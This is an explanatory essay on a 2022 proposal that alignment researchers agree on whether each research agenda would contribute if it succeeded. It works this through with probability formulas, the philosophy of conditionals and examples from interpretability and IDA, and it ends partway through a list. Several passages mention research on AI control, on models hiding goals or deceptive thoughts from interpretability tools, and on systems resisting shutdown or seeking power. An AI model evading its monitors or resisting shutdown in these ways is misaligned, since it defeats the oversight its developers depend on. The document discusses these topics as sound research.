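# Agreeing on whether an AI alignment research agenda would help if it succeeded

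## The disagreement among alignment researchers and the 2022 proposal

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Solving it would not prevent all harm, because an aligned system can still do damage if the people directing it want it to. The term "AI alignment" came into use around 2016, and researchers have approached the problem in very different ways. Some try to work out what a neural network is computing, others design training methods that produce better behaviour, and a few prove theorems about idealised agents rather than study present-day systems. They disagree about which of these efforts deserve more people and money, and sometimes about whether a rival effort would help even if it went as planned.

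*Disagreements about Alignment* (ojorgensen, 2022), posted on 9 August 2022 to LessWrong, an online forum that carries a good deal of alignment research, suggested a way to narrow the dispute. It proposed that researchers try to agree on whether a given approach, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning a highly capable AI system. This is a smaller question than which approach is best.

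### The terms of the dispute

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that the technical literature calls "alignment". Task Reliability requires that an AI system do what its users and developers want. Social Judiciousness requires that a deployed system's outputs not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems that optimise for outcomes people do not want, and that may hide their real objectives until nobody can interfere. The 2022 proposal combines the first and third. It defines alignment as building systems that do what we actually want, which is almost exactly Task Reliability, but the reason it gives for caring is existential risk from very capable systems, which is the worry behind Takeover Avoidance.

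Those very capable systems are called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose definition also varies. ojorgensen used it loosely, to mean AI systems at least as capable as humans across a range of domains. Jha and colleagues quote two stricter definitions from leading laboratories. On Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, a system is "competent" when it matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI only if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most of the jobs that have economic value. A system could plausibly meet ojorgensen's definition well before it met OpenAI's.

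A research agenda is a programme of work with a stated goal and a method for reaching it. Its theory of change is the chain of steps by which the results are supposed to lead to aligned systems. For example, Arb Research, a group that surveys the field every year, describes an agenda called pragmatic interpretability in its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Its most ambitious practitioners hope to reverse-engineer a network completely, while the pragmatic ones have given that up for lighter tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that detects a concept, such as deception, in the network's internal activity. Another is steering, which means directly altering that activity to push the network's output in a chosen direction.

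In this theory of change, researchers apply these skills to concrete safety problems, which lets them develop monitoring and control tools quickly, and the tools then have a measurable effect on real problems such as detecting a model's hidden goals. The summary places the problems "on the path to AGI" but omits the last step, which is that tools of this kind will still work when the system under study is as capable as the people studying it.

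Other researchers doubt that link. The same review lists an agenda called High-Actuation Spaces, which starts from the claim that interpretability assumes a stable computational base, namely the linear algebra that today's networks run on graphics chips. On this view, probes and steering will not transfer if later AI uses a different base, such as hardware modelled on neurons. If that is right, pragmatic interpretability could hit every target its practitioners have set and still do little for the alignment of AGI. The two camps disagree about what would follow if the probes worked on current models, even if they agree on how likely that is.

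The review covers dozens of agendas, whose premises often differ this much. Post-training teams at most large laboratories nudge models towards better behaviour by optimising their outputs. The reviewers estimate that this work occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Researchers on AI control assume that early powerful systems will be misaligned and will try to subvert safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work from such systems anyway. Researchers on agent foundations try to clarify concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, hoping the results will help align a strong superintelligence. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and do not claim expertise in most of them, so the list is better evidence of what people are trying than of how well the work is going.

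Alignment researchers also disagree among themselves. From late 2021 a group of prominent researchers held a long series of written discussions, known as the MIRI conversations after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Towards the end, Rob Bensinger compiled a list of questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree a lot. The blog post *what is ai alignment about* (2022) reproduces the list. One question was which research directions are potentially useful, and which plans for developing aligned AGI have a chance of working. Another was whether alignment is hard in the way that writing a secure operating system that works on the first try is hard, or in the way that the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project were hard. People who answer that question differently will want different research done.

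### Rowing and steering

ojorgensen described what was missing with a metaphor from an earlier forum post, very probably Karnofsky's *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021). Karnofsky compared the world to a ship and asked how a well-meaning passenger might help. Rowing means helping the ship reach its current destination faster, for example by advancing science and economic growth, while steering means navigating towards a better destination.

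*Disagreements about Alignment* uses the words in a slightly different sense. Rowing means pursuing work within a given research agenda, and steering means examining the foundations of agendas to decide which are worth pursuing. Everyone involved already wants aligned AGI, but it is uncertain whether a given agenda leads there. For example, training a better probe is rowing, while asking whether probes could ever reveal the plans of a system that is trying to conceal them is steering.

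The post calls for three kinds of steering work: understanding the assumptions behind the various agendas, understanding each agenda's theory of change, and trying to build consensus on whether each agenda, if it succeeded, would meaningfully contribute to aligning an AGI system. ojorgensen calls a field "sound" once much of this work is done.

The proposal explicitly does not require researchers to agree that agenda X is the most promising or the most likely to succeed. A researcher might think that reverse-engineering a frontier model is very unlikely to work, and choose another agenda for that reason, but still agree that a complete reverse-engineering would help greatly. Earlier drafts of the post called the desired state of the field "paradigmatic", but ojorgensen dropped the word because it suggested something too narrow and rigid. On this view, the field would be no better off if everyone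 pursued similar directions.

### Why agreement might not come by itself

It is fair to ask why anyone should have to work at this. Physicists did not, on the whole, organise a campaign for consensus about quantum mechanics. The answer in the post can be set out in steps:

1. In most sciences, rival frameworks predict different results for some experiment, researchers run the experiment, and over time the field drops the frameworks that keep getting it wrong.
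2. Rival alignment frameworks differ over what will happen with AGI systems, and nobody had an AGI system to experiment on.
3. The first attempt to align one may also be the only attempt, in which case the decisive evidence would arrive too late to guide the choice of framework.
4. Research within a framework adds results but does not, by itself, show whether the framework's assumptions hold for AGI.
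5. So ordinary research may never bring the field to agreement, and somebody has to pursue agreement deliberately.

ojorgensen answers two objections to this conclusion. The first is that science steers itself, and ojorgensen uses the history of quantum mechanics to make the strongest case for it. In the late nineteenth century, physicists observed black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, and the results did not match the predictions of classical mechanics. One bad result rarely overturns a theory, since its defenders can always blame the instruments. But these excuses become less believable as they accumulate, and physicists eventually adopted a theory that predicted microscopic phenomena much better. They did this through the normal work of making and testing theories, that is, through rowing, and nobody needed to set aside time to examine foundations. According to the objection,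 perhaps alignment will go the same way.

The reply is that this mechanism needs a test that someone can run. Two of the post's example assumptions are that interpretability will be impossible once a system has passed human capabilities, and that all AGI systems have an interest in resisting being turned off. Each matters a great deal to some agenda, but in 2022 no experiment could check either directly. There may also be only one attempt, which would make the problem worse. ojorgensen points out that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted this possibility even while setting out his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic founders. In the worst case, experimental evidence on such assumptions would never arrive in time to be used.

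The strength of this reply depends on how far results on weaker systems carry over to AGI, and the post concedes that researchers disagree sharply about that. The weaker systems have also become much more capable. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released seven months after the post appeared. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Under the post's loose definition of AGI, it is harder than it was in 2022 to say that there is no AGI to test on, so more of the argument now rests on the claim about a single attempt.

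The second objection is that, although experiment alone is not enough, researchers have other ways of finding things out. It draws on Adam Shimi's essay sequence *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, which analyses "epistemic strategies", his term for methods of producing knowledge. The main strategy is proof in mathematics and the cycle of modelling, predicting and testing in science. Shimi compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, where researchers have no patients to examine and no way to try a drug, so they have to take methods from wherever they can get them.

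Some of those methods have produced results. Alex Turner and colleagues, for example, studied the suspicion that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources. They modelled an agent that moves between states of an environment, and represented its goal by the reward attached to each state. They could then turn any one goal into a family of goals by shuffling which state carries which reward. They proved, without needing an AGI to study, that if the environment has certain symmetries, the best policy for a majority of the goals in each family includes subgoals like self-preservation and acquiring resources. So perhaps the field can come to understand its agendas by continuing to use a mixture of proofs, models and experiments.

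ojorgensen answers that using a method and understanding why it should be trusted are two different activities. In engineering the difference hardly matters, because if the bridge stands up, nobody needs to inspect the assumptions behind the design. Alignment researchers cannot load the bridge. Turner's theorem shows the difficulty well. As Shimi stresses in his discussion of it, the theorem does not say that every goal leads to power-seeking, and it does not say that people training an AI system would pick a goal at random from the shuffled family. Whether it tells us anything about a system somebody actually builds depends on how training selects goals, and proving more theorems of the same type would not settle that. Shimi raises similar questions about John Wentworth's selection theorems, which try to derive what sorts of agents will arise from a given selection pressure in a given environment.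 The environment may be too idealised, or "most of the time" may have a definition that does not match anything in practice.

The post also gives a more applied example, which ojorgensen offers tentatively as a reading of Ethan Perez's theory of change. The plan is to build successively more powerful systems, each hopefully still aligned, with people checking them at every stage. The checks include interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and scalable oversight (techniques for supervising work too difficult to judge directly). For instance, an AI mathematician might write out its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to verify one at a time. Improving any of these techniques advances the agenda but does little to settle whether the whole sequence would end in an aligned AGI.

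I find nothing in these replies that shows deliberate effort would succeed where ordinary research fails.

The lack of a decisive experiment hampers people arguing about an agenda's foundations as much as people working within it. Even if work within existing agendas is insufficient, it doesn't follow that work on their foundations would succeed. ojorgensen wrote the post while still forming a view of the field, warned that it might rest on a misunderstanding, and acknowledged drawbacks, including that firm foundations may be too hard to establish. ojorgensen concluded only that the problem looked tractable enough to justify some attempts, such as stating assumptions more clearly, red-teaming whole agendas and holding conferences on their foundations.

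## What the conditional claim says

ojorgensen hoped, in *Disagreements about Alignment*, that researchers could agree on sentences of the form "if research agenda X is successful, it will have meaningfully contributed" to the alignment of AGI. In conversation people easily confuse such a claim with a judgement of how promising the agenda is, or how likely it is to succeed. Someone who calls an agenda a dead end may mean that it won't work, or that it wouldn't matter much if it did, and the two complaints call for quite different replies.

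### Likelihood, contribution and promise

Let s be the agenda's likelihood of success, meaning the probability that it will reach its stated goal if people pursue it. Deciding what counts as reaching the goal is hard, so suppose for now that everyone has settled it. Let c be the agenda's contribution, meaning the probability that AGI turns out aligned if somebody brings about that success, minus the probability that AGI turns out aligned if nobody does.

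The promise of the agenda depends on both. Let g be the probability of a good outcome without the agenda's success. If people pursue the agenda, then with probability s it succeeds and the probability of a good outcome rises to g + c. With probability 1 − s it fails and the probability stays at g. The average is

s(g + c) + (1 − s)g = g + sc

so pursuing the agenda raises the probability of a good outcome by

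gain = s × c

Two researchers might both put c at 0.3, thinking, for example, that success would raise the chance of aligned AGI from 0.4 to 0.7. If one puts s at 0.05 and the other at 0.5, their expected gains are 0.015 and 0.15. This tenfold disagreement about the value of the work could easily lead one of them to join the project and the other to advise a funder against it. They still agree completely on the conditional claim, which is all that the 2022 proposal requires.

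A third researcher puts s at 0.5 and c at 0.03, which gives a gain of 0.015, the same as for the researcher who thought the agenda was a long shot. These two would rank the agenda the same, but they disagree by a factor of ten about how much its success would help. So a field could agree on its rankings without having the kind of agreement that ojorgensen wanted.

The formula leaves out some things that matter to anyone choosing what to work on, including the value of failed work. ojorgensen points out that if researchers discover that an agenda rests on false premises, they can move to a sounder one. If a failed attempt raises the probability of a good outcome by f, the gain is s × c + (1 − s) × f. For the long shot above, with s at 0.05 and c at 0.3, even an f of 0.02 adds 0.019, which is more than the 0.015 from the chance of success. Agreement on c alone would therefore leave out more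 than half of the gain.

The conditional claim also leaves out what else researchers could work on, so an agenda with a respectable gain can still be a poor use of their time. It leaves out side effects too, which may occur whether or not the agenda succeeds. For instance, studying how neural networks work internally might help people build more capable networks sooner, and this could happen long before anyone reverse-engineers a whole model. These omissions are not defects, because the claim was never meant to settle what people should do, but they do mean that two researchers can agree on both s and c and still reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead.

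### What "if" can mean

I defined c using the phrase "if somebody brings the success about" rather than the simpler "if the agenda succeeds" because the two can give very different numbers. Philosophers have long argued about what "if" means, and some of their distinctions matter here.

On the simplest account, the one in logic textbooks, "If A, B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, revised 2025) gives a good argument for it. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know is that at least one of them is red. You can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. This requires no connection between the balls, only the knowledge that one combination, neither ball being red, does not occur.

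The account goes wrong when A is unlikely, because the whole conditional is true whenever A is false. In the entry's example, you are 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a certain job, 9% sure that she will be offered it and not decline, and 1% sure that she will be offered it and decline. It is sensible to be 10% sure that she will decline if she is offered the job, since she declines in one in ten of the cases where she gets an offer. But the material conditional has a probability of 91%, because it is also true in all the cases where she gets no offer.

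On this reading, consensus about alignment agendas would be very easy to reach but worthless, because the less likely people thought an agenda was to succeed, the more confident they would have to be in the conditional claim about it. Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 5% chance of success and thinks that success would have only a 10% chance of contributing anything. The material conditional "if it succeeds, it will contribute" is false only when the agenda succeeds and contributes nothing, which has a probability of 4.5%, so the researcher would have to be 95.5% confident in the conditional. If the chance of success fell to 1%, that confidence would have to rise to 99.1%.

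H. P. Grice, a philosopher of language, defended the material reading by distinguishing what is true from what is helpful to say. If you know that John is in the pub, it is true but misleading to tell someone that he is either in the pub or in the library. Perhaps conditionals about hopeless agendas are likewise true but odd to assert. But the difficulty also concerns what people believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies. Someone who thinks John is in the pub can reasonably disbelieve that if he isn't there, he is in the library.

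A better account comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, who in 1929 described what two people do when they argue about "if p, will q?" and are unsure of p. They are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then deciding how strongly to believe q on that basis. This procedure is now known as the Ramsey test. From the 1960s the philosopher Ernest Adams developed it into a theory in which confidence in "if A, B" is the conditional probability of B given A:

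P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If you think there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's test will be on conditionals, and a 40% chance that it will be on conditionals and you will pass, then you are 80% confident that you will pass if it is on conditionals. The chance that the test will be on some other subject does not affect the answer. The 2022 proposal needs this property so that a researcher can think success very unlikely and still assign a definite probability, high or low, to what would follow from it.

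In 1976 David Lewis proved that no proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. So if Adams is right, researchers who agree on an "if" sentence are making the same judgement under the same supposition, not sharing a belief about the world that could turn out true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes Ramsey's related point that if p turns out false, the degrees of belief are "rendered void". So if an agenda fails, nobody is shown to be right about what its success would have done. Since most agendas probably will fail, most of these judgements will never be tested.

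Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that recent experiments undermine much of the evidence that ordinary people treat the probability of "if A, B" as the conditional probability. Researchers can agree to interpret such probabilities in Adams's way, but anyone surveying them shouldn't assume that they already do.

In Ramsey's test, we learn, or pretend to learn, that something is the case. Sometimes we instead want to know what would happen if something were different. Adams illustrated the contrast in 1970 with two sentences, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today" is unjustified, because we know that Kennedy is dead and would conclude that somebody else shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today"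 is justified. We judge the first sentence by keeping our knowledge of the effect and revising our opinion about the cause, and the second by changing the cause and letting the effect change with it. Philosophers call the first an indicative conditional and the second a counterfactual.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known theory of counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states it roughly as follows. B would be true if A were true when B is true in all the possible worlds where A is true and which are otherwise closest to the actual world. Suppose somebody warns you that touching a wire will give you a shock, and you leave it alone. The warning was correct if you get a shock in a world just like ours, with the same current in the wire, except that you touch it.

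The theory's answers depend on what "closest" means. Lewis first took it to mean most similar overall, and in 1975 Kit Fine raised an objection. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles is much more like our own than one in which there was a nuclear war, so Lewis's theory gave the wrong answer. The same mistake would affect judgements about alignment research. If AGI is going to turn out badly, then the most similar world in which some agenda succeeds is one where it also turns out badly, and no agenda would seem to contribute anything. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what should count towards closeness, and in his ranking rough similarity in how events later turn out counts for little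 or nothing.

More recent work doesn't use similarity. The interventionist account, which the same entry traces to research on causal models by Judea Pearl and others, uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate "if A were true", you delete every arrow leading into A, set A to true, and recalculate only what lies downstream. Writers in this tradition use P(B | do(A)) for the probability of B after such an intervention, to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability, P(B | A).

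### Success as evidence that the problem was easy

The distinction between these two probabilities matters because there is reason to expect them to differ for alignment research. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and if it is easy, research agendas are more likely to succeed and AGI is more likely to turn out well anyway.

Suppose alignment is easy or hard with equal probability. If it is easy, a certain agenda succeeds with probability 0.8, and if it is hard, with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the outcome is good with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard, whatever the research does. By stipulation, then, the agenda makes no difference at all. Here is what happens in a thousand cases:

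| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda succeeds | 400 cases, 360 end well | 100 cases, 10 end well | 500 cases, 370 end well |
| Agenda fails | 100 cases, 90 end well | 400 cases, 40 end well | 500 cases, 130 end well |

The agenda's gain is zero, even though a good outcome has probability 0.74 given success (370 out of 500) and 0.26 given failure (130 out of 500). A researcher who applied Ramsey's test to "if this agenda succeeds, will AGI be aligned?" would correctly answer 0.74. The researcher might then subtract 0.26 and wrongly conclude that success raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.48, and that the agenda, with an even chance of success, has a gain of 0.24. That would make it more promising than anything in the earlier examples.

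The agenda's apparent benefit disappears under an intervention that sets the agenda to "succeeded" and deletes the arrow from the difficulty of alignment to the agenda's success. Alignment is still equally likely to be easy or hard, so the chance of a good outcome is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5. Setting the agenda to "failed" also gives 0.5, so the difference, c, is zero.

People who study prediction markets have run into the same problem. Some of them want to use conditional markets to choose policies. In these markets, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a certain condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that the prices reflect P(A | B), when the decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)). For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about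 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Dynomight reads randomised trials as suggesting that taking the vitamin reduces the risk only a little, if at all. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, works through a case with the same structure as the alignment example. In it, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both who wins an American election and whether a nuclear attack follows. The market price therefore links the winner to the attack, even though the winner doesn't influence whether it happens.

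The error can also hide a real benefit. Dynomight imagines traders who think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but who have heard rumours that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, that would tend to confirm the rumours, and she might go on to damage the company too. So the price conditional on firing him could be low even though firing him would help. Similarly, if people completed an alignment agenda only after some alarming failure, its success would be a bad sign even though the agenda itself was useful.

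Hanson, replying to Dynomight, argued that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, but he didn't say which kind decisions require. His advice is reasonable for someone designing a market, but researchers trying to agree on c still have to choose which kind to use.

Medicine handles this by randomising, which breaks the link between the treatment and everything else about the patient. Nobody can randomly assign success to research agendas. A funder could at most randomise which agendas get money, but that would measure the effect of funding, which depends on s as well as c. For now, the only way to remove the effect of an easy problem from an estimate of c is to reason about that effect explicitly.

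### The reading the proposal needs

The proposal therefore needs the counterfactual reading, understood as an intervention. On this reading, we suppose that someone makes the agenda succeed while the difficulty of alignment stays the same, and we ask how much the probability of a good outcome changes.

The wording of a conditional doesn't guarantee this reading. ojorgensen's sentence is in the indicative, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether conditionals with "will" belong with other indicatives or with counterfactuals. Before a coin toss you can say "if it lands heads, you will win", and after it has landed tails you can say "if it had landed heads, you would have won", apparently expressing much the same thought. Rewriting the sentence with "would" doesn't guarantee the reading either. Suppose a friend who enjoys danger but doesn't want to die is sitting on the edge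 of a roof. You can say that if your friend jumped, the fall would be fatal. You can also say that if your friend had jumped, there would have been a net, because only a net would have persuaded your friend to jump. Philosophers call the second kind a backtracking counterfactual, since it reasons from the supposed event to its likely causes. Another example is "If we managed to reverse-engineer a frontier model, that would be because networks had turned out to be simple, so alignment would be going well". Pruss (2003) reports in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that Lewis held such sentences to be usually false. Deleting the arrows into the supposed event rules out backtracking because it removes the links from the event's causes.

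The verb "contributed" is helpful because success that merely shows the problem was easy has not contributed to anything. A careful reader could suppose, in Ramsey's way, that the agenda has succeeded, and then ask, within that supposition, what the success caused. In the thousand cases above, the correct answer is nothing. People can go wrong when they shorten the sentence to "if X succeeds, we'll be in good shape", which leaves out "contributed".

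This combined reading also fixes a flaw in the formula. Multiplying s by c assumes that the chance of success is unrelated to how much success would help, which may well be false. Suppose the probabilities of success stay the same, but success raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.4 when alignment is hard and makes no difference when it is easy. On average, s is 0.5 and c is 0.15, so the formula gives a gain of 0.075. But when alignment is hard the agenda succeeds only one time in five, so the true gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.03. The formula gives the right answer if c is averaged over only the cases in which the agenda succeeds. Alignment is easy in four fifths of those cases, so c is 0.06 and the gain is 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.03. In practice it is probably simpler for researchers to state c separately for an easy problem and a hard one. Two people who seem to disagree about an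 agenda may then find that they disagree only about how hard alignment is.

The conditional claim doesn't depend on whether decisions should use conditional or causal probabilities, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two isolated players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the players think alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, so conditional probabilities favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour not cooperating. In the alignment case, researchers and funders choose whether to pursue an agenda, and that choice is normally no evidence that alignment is easy. Only success is evidence of that, and nobody can choose whether an agenda succeeds. In the thousand cases, the probability of a good outcome is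 0.5 on either kind of probability, whether or not anybody pursues the agenda.

The first of two remaining limits is that counterfactuals depend on background facts that people rarely state. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but not in a room without oxygen. Similarly, a researcher might accept that working probes for deception would help, then withdraw the claim on hearing that AGI will run on a different kind of hardware. Researchers who want to agree on c have to say which conditions they are holding fixed.

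The second limit concerns agendas whose success is impossible. ojorgensen mentions ambitious value learning, roughly the plan to work out what people value from how they behave. Stuart Armstrong's work suggests that this may be impossible under assumptions that had looked reasonable. If so, the agenda succeeds in no possible world, and on the standard theories every counterfactual about its success is trivially true, including both "it would have helped" and "it would have made things worse". Some philosophers add impossible worlds to their theories to avoid this result, but they disagree about how to decide which impossible worlds are closest. Ramsey's test doesn't solve the problem either, because the conditional probability is undefined when P(A) is zero. A researcher who thinks s is exactly zero can't usefully join a consensus about c, and would do better to propose a weaker version of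 success that might happen.

### Heilmeier's questions

Research funders have separated these questions for about fifty years without drawing on the philosophy. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for judging proposed programmes. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which the agency still applies to every proposal. The third is what is new in the approach and why the proposers think it will succeed, which concerns s. The fourth is "Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make?" This is very nearly the question about c, and the word "difference" suggests the causal reading.

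Other questions on the list cover much of what the formula leaves out, including the risks, the cost, the time required, and the mid-term and final "exams" used to check for success. The question about risks could cover both the chance of failure, which belongs with s, and the harm the work might do, which belongs with side effects. The list is now used well beyond the military. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) shows that the American health research agency modelled on DARPA uses it, and The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?* describes it as a guide to programme selection at many such agencies.

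This is decent evidence that people can answer the question about contribution separately when a form requires it, but weaker evidence for the 2022 proposal as a whole. The people who answer Heilmeier's fourth question are seeking funding, so they have an incentive to answer generously, and convincing one official may be enough to start a programme. ojorgensen wanted researchers who have no stake in an agenda, and may think it will fail, to accept the same answer, which is more demanding.

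## What counts as an agenda succeeding

Two researchers cannot usefully compare their values of c until they agree on what the agenda would have to achieve. If they define success as "AGI is aligned", then every agenda would help if it succeeded. Suppose the probability of a good outcome would otherwise be 0.4. Success raises it to 1, so c is 0.6 for interpretability, for agent foundations, and even for an agenda with almost no chance of working. The researchers now agree about c, but only because this definition makes their whole disagreement about s.

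They could instead define success as publishing good papers. A competent group will almost certainly manage that, so s, the probability of success, is close to 1. But good papers may contain nothing that AGI developers can use, so the claim that the agenda would help if it succeeded is probably false.

A useful success condition lies between these. It describes a result that could plausibly help, and people can check whether the agenda has reached it without first settling whether anyone has solved alignment. The condition should also leave out the word "alignment" because it is ambiguous. Jha and colleagues argue that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense while being counterproductive in another. If the condition used the word, two people who understood it differently could examine the same system and disagree about whether the agenda had succeeded.

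### Iterated distillation and amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), an agenda developed mainly by Paul Christiano, is a plan for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge. It starts with a person and an AI assistant that can answer fairly simple questions. Given a hard question, the person breaks it into parts, gives each part to a copy of the assistant, and assembles the answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies can do more together than any of them could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate the whole team. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that the system becomes very capable while still giving answers that the person, with enough help, would have given.

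The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps how the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another, tried to include IDA in its map. It took success to mean a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual high-level machine intelligence. By this it meant machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or quickly learn to do it. That is a higher standard than ojorgensen's loose definition of AGI, though the difference doesn't matter much here. In the project's model, IDA succeeds if and only if it meets three conditions:

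- In time: researchers finish the work before anyone builds the machine. The finishing date depends on investment and luck, and researchers may gain some extra time if people recognise a "fire alarm" that makes them take the danger seriously.
- Competitive: the system is not prohibitively expensive to train, it holds its own against rival systems when people use it, and teams of aligned agents can reach any level of capability.
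- Outer aligned at optimum: every model that does as well as possible on the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseers want.

These conditions are more useful than the original definition because people could measure the costs, compare the dates, and argue about the training objective on theoretical grounds without knowing whether a particular AGI was aligned. Requiring a vetted procedure for aligning an actual AGI, by contrast, is nearly the same as the trivial success condition.

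The conditions and the definition describe different achievements. Outer alignment means the training objective is good, and inner alignment means the trained model pursues that objective rather than something else that happened to score well in training. The project team thought that IDA addressed outer alignment but not necessarily inner alignment. They were unsure which parts of the problem it was supposed to solve, or how a partial solution would fit into a full one. So IDA could meet all three conditions and still produce a misaligned system.

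This makes a large difference to c. Suppose a good outcome requires both kinds of alignment, and that without IDA people would get outer alignment with probability 0.3 and inner alignment with probability 0.2, independently. The probability of a good outcome would then be 0.06. A procedure that aligned the whole system would raise it to 1 if everyone used it, so c would be 0.94. Meeting the three conditions would guarantee only outer alignment, which would raise the probability to 0.2, so c would be 0.14.

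The modelers also could not say what would follow if IDA fell short. Their model had a single output, success or failure, so a procedure slightly too expensive to compete counted the same as no procedure at all. They did not know how researchers themselves thought about work that missed its goal but produced useful insights or helped another agenda, partly because few people had written down how their agendas were supposed to reduce risk. The model made the problem harder by giving each agenda a largely separate path to impact, when a half-finished agenda may well do most of its good through other people's work.

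The authors had the same trouble with interpretability, which is a component of many other plans. In a 2022 analysis of interpretability as a safety agenda, Evan Murphy looked at eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had compared. Murphy found that all of them, including those based on amplification, relied on tools for seeing inside the model. If he is right, IDA's contribution depends heavily on how far interpretability has advanced.

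### The many aims of interpretability

IDA at least has one recognisable end point, whereas interpretability researchers have many aims, and some start work without choosing one. The most ambitious aim is complete reverse-engineering, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field. Many attendees at a 2023 workshop for AI researchers were already excited about studying the internals of models, and *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise designed to help them think through what they were aiming for.

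*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2022), which inspired the exercise, collects what Nanda counted as 19 arguments for why interpretability matters. These arguments depend on very different research results. To audit a finished model, developers need to be able to find any misalignment in it. Nanda thought that auditing only for deception would require much less, and that looking at random parts of the model might be enough. To use an interpretability tool during training, developers need one that keeps working even though training may favour models that fool it. In one entry, Nanda asks whether understanding our black boxes needs a theory of impact at all.

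Nanda was more optimistic about using the tools to audit finished models than about using them in training, while others in his discussion group held the opposite view. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally. If sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from them. A commenter replied that the better comparison was a group of five-year-olds reading his mind, whom he could probably fool. The two had very different deceivers in mind, so "a tool that detects deception" is not yet a success condition.

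Even a perfect audit might not help much. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that if the audit shows a model to be safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If the audit shows the model to be dangerous, the developer won't release it, but a less careful developer may release something similar. Shah's point can be put as a formula. Let m be the probability that the model is misaligned, d the probability that the audit catches this if so, and r the probability that catching it leads to a good outcome. Ignoring false alarms,

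c = m × d × r

If m is 0.5 and r is 0.1, then c is only 0.05, even with a perfect audit. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave a further reason to expect a low r. A developer who finds a dangerous model can't just train another and hope for better luck, because unless the developer understands what went wrong, the next model will probably have the same fault.

Another participant imagined every major laboratory using the tools and taking the others' warnings seriously. That might raise r to 0.6 and c to 0.3. This success condition is also harder to meet, because people must adopt the tools as well as invent them, so s must be lower. Shah later added that he had undersold auditing, since developers may be less inclined to race against a rival they know is checking its models carefully.

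Murphy's analysis started from the results instead. He imagined seven breakthroughs:

1. Full understanding of any neural network.
2. Detecting whether a model is pursuing a goal of its own, and reading off exactly what the goal is.
3. Detecting every lie that a model tells.
4. Verifying that a model cares only about the near future.
5. Locating a model's beliefs about what it has observed.
6. Detecting whether a model contains a model of human beings.
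7. Identifying a model's beliefs about how training differs from real use.

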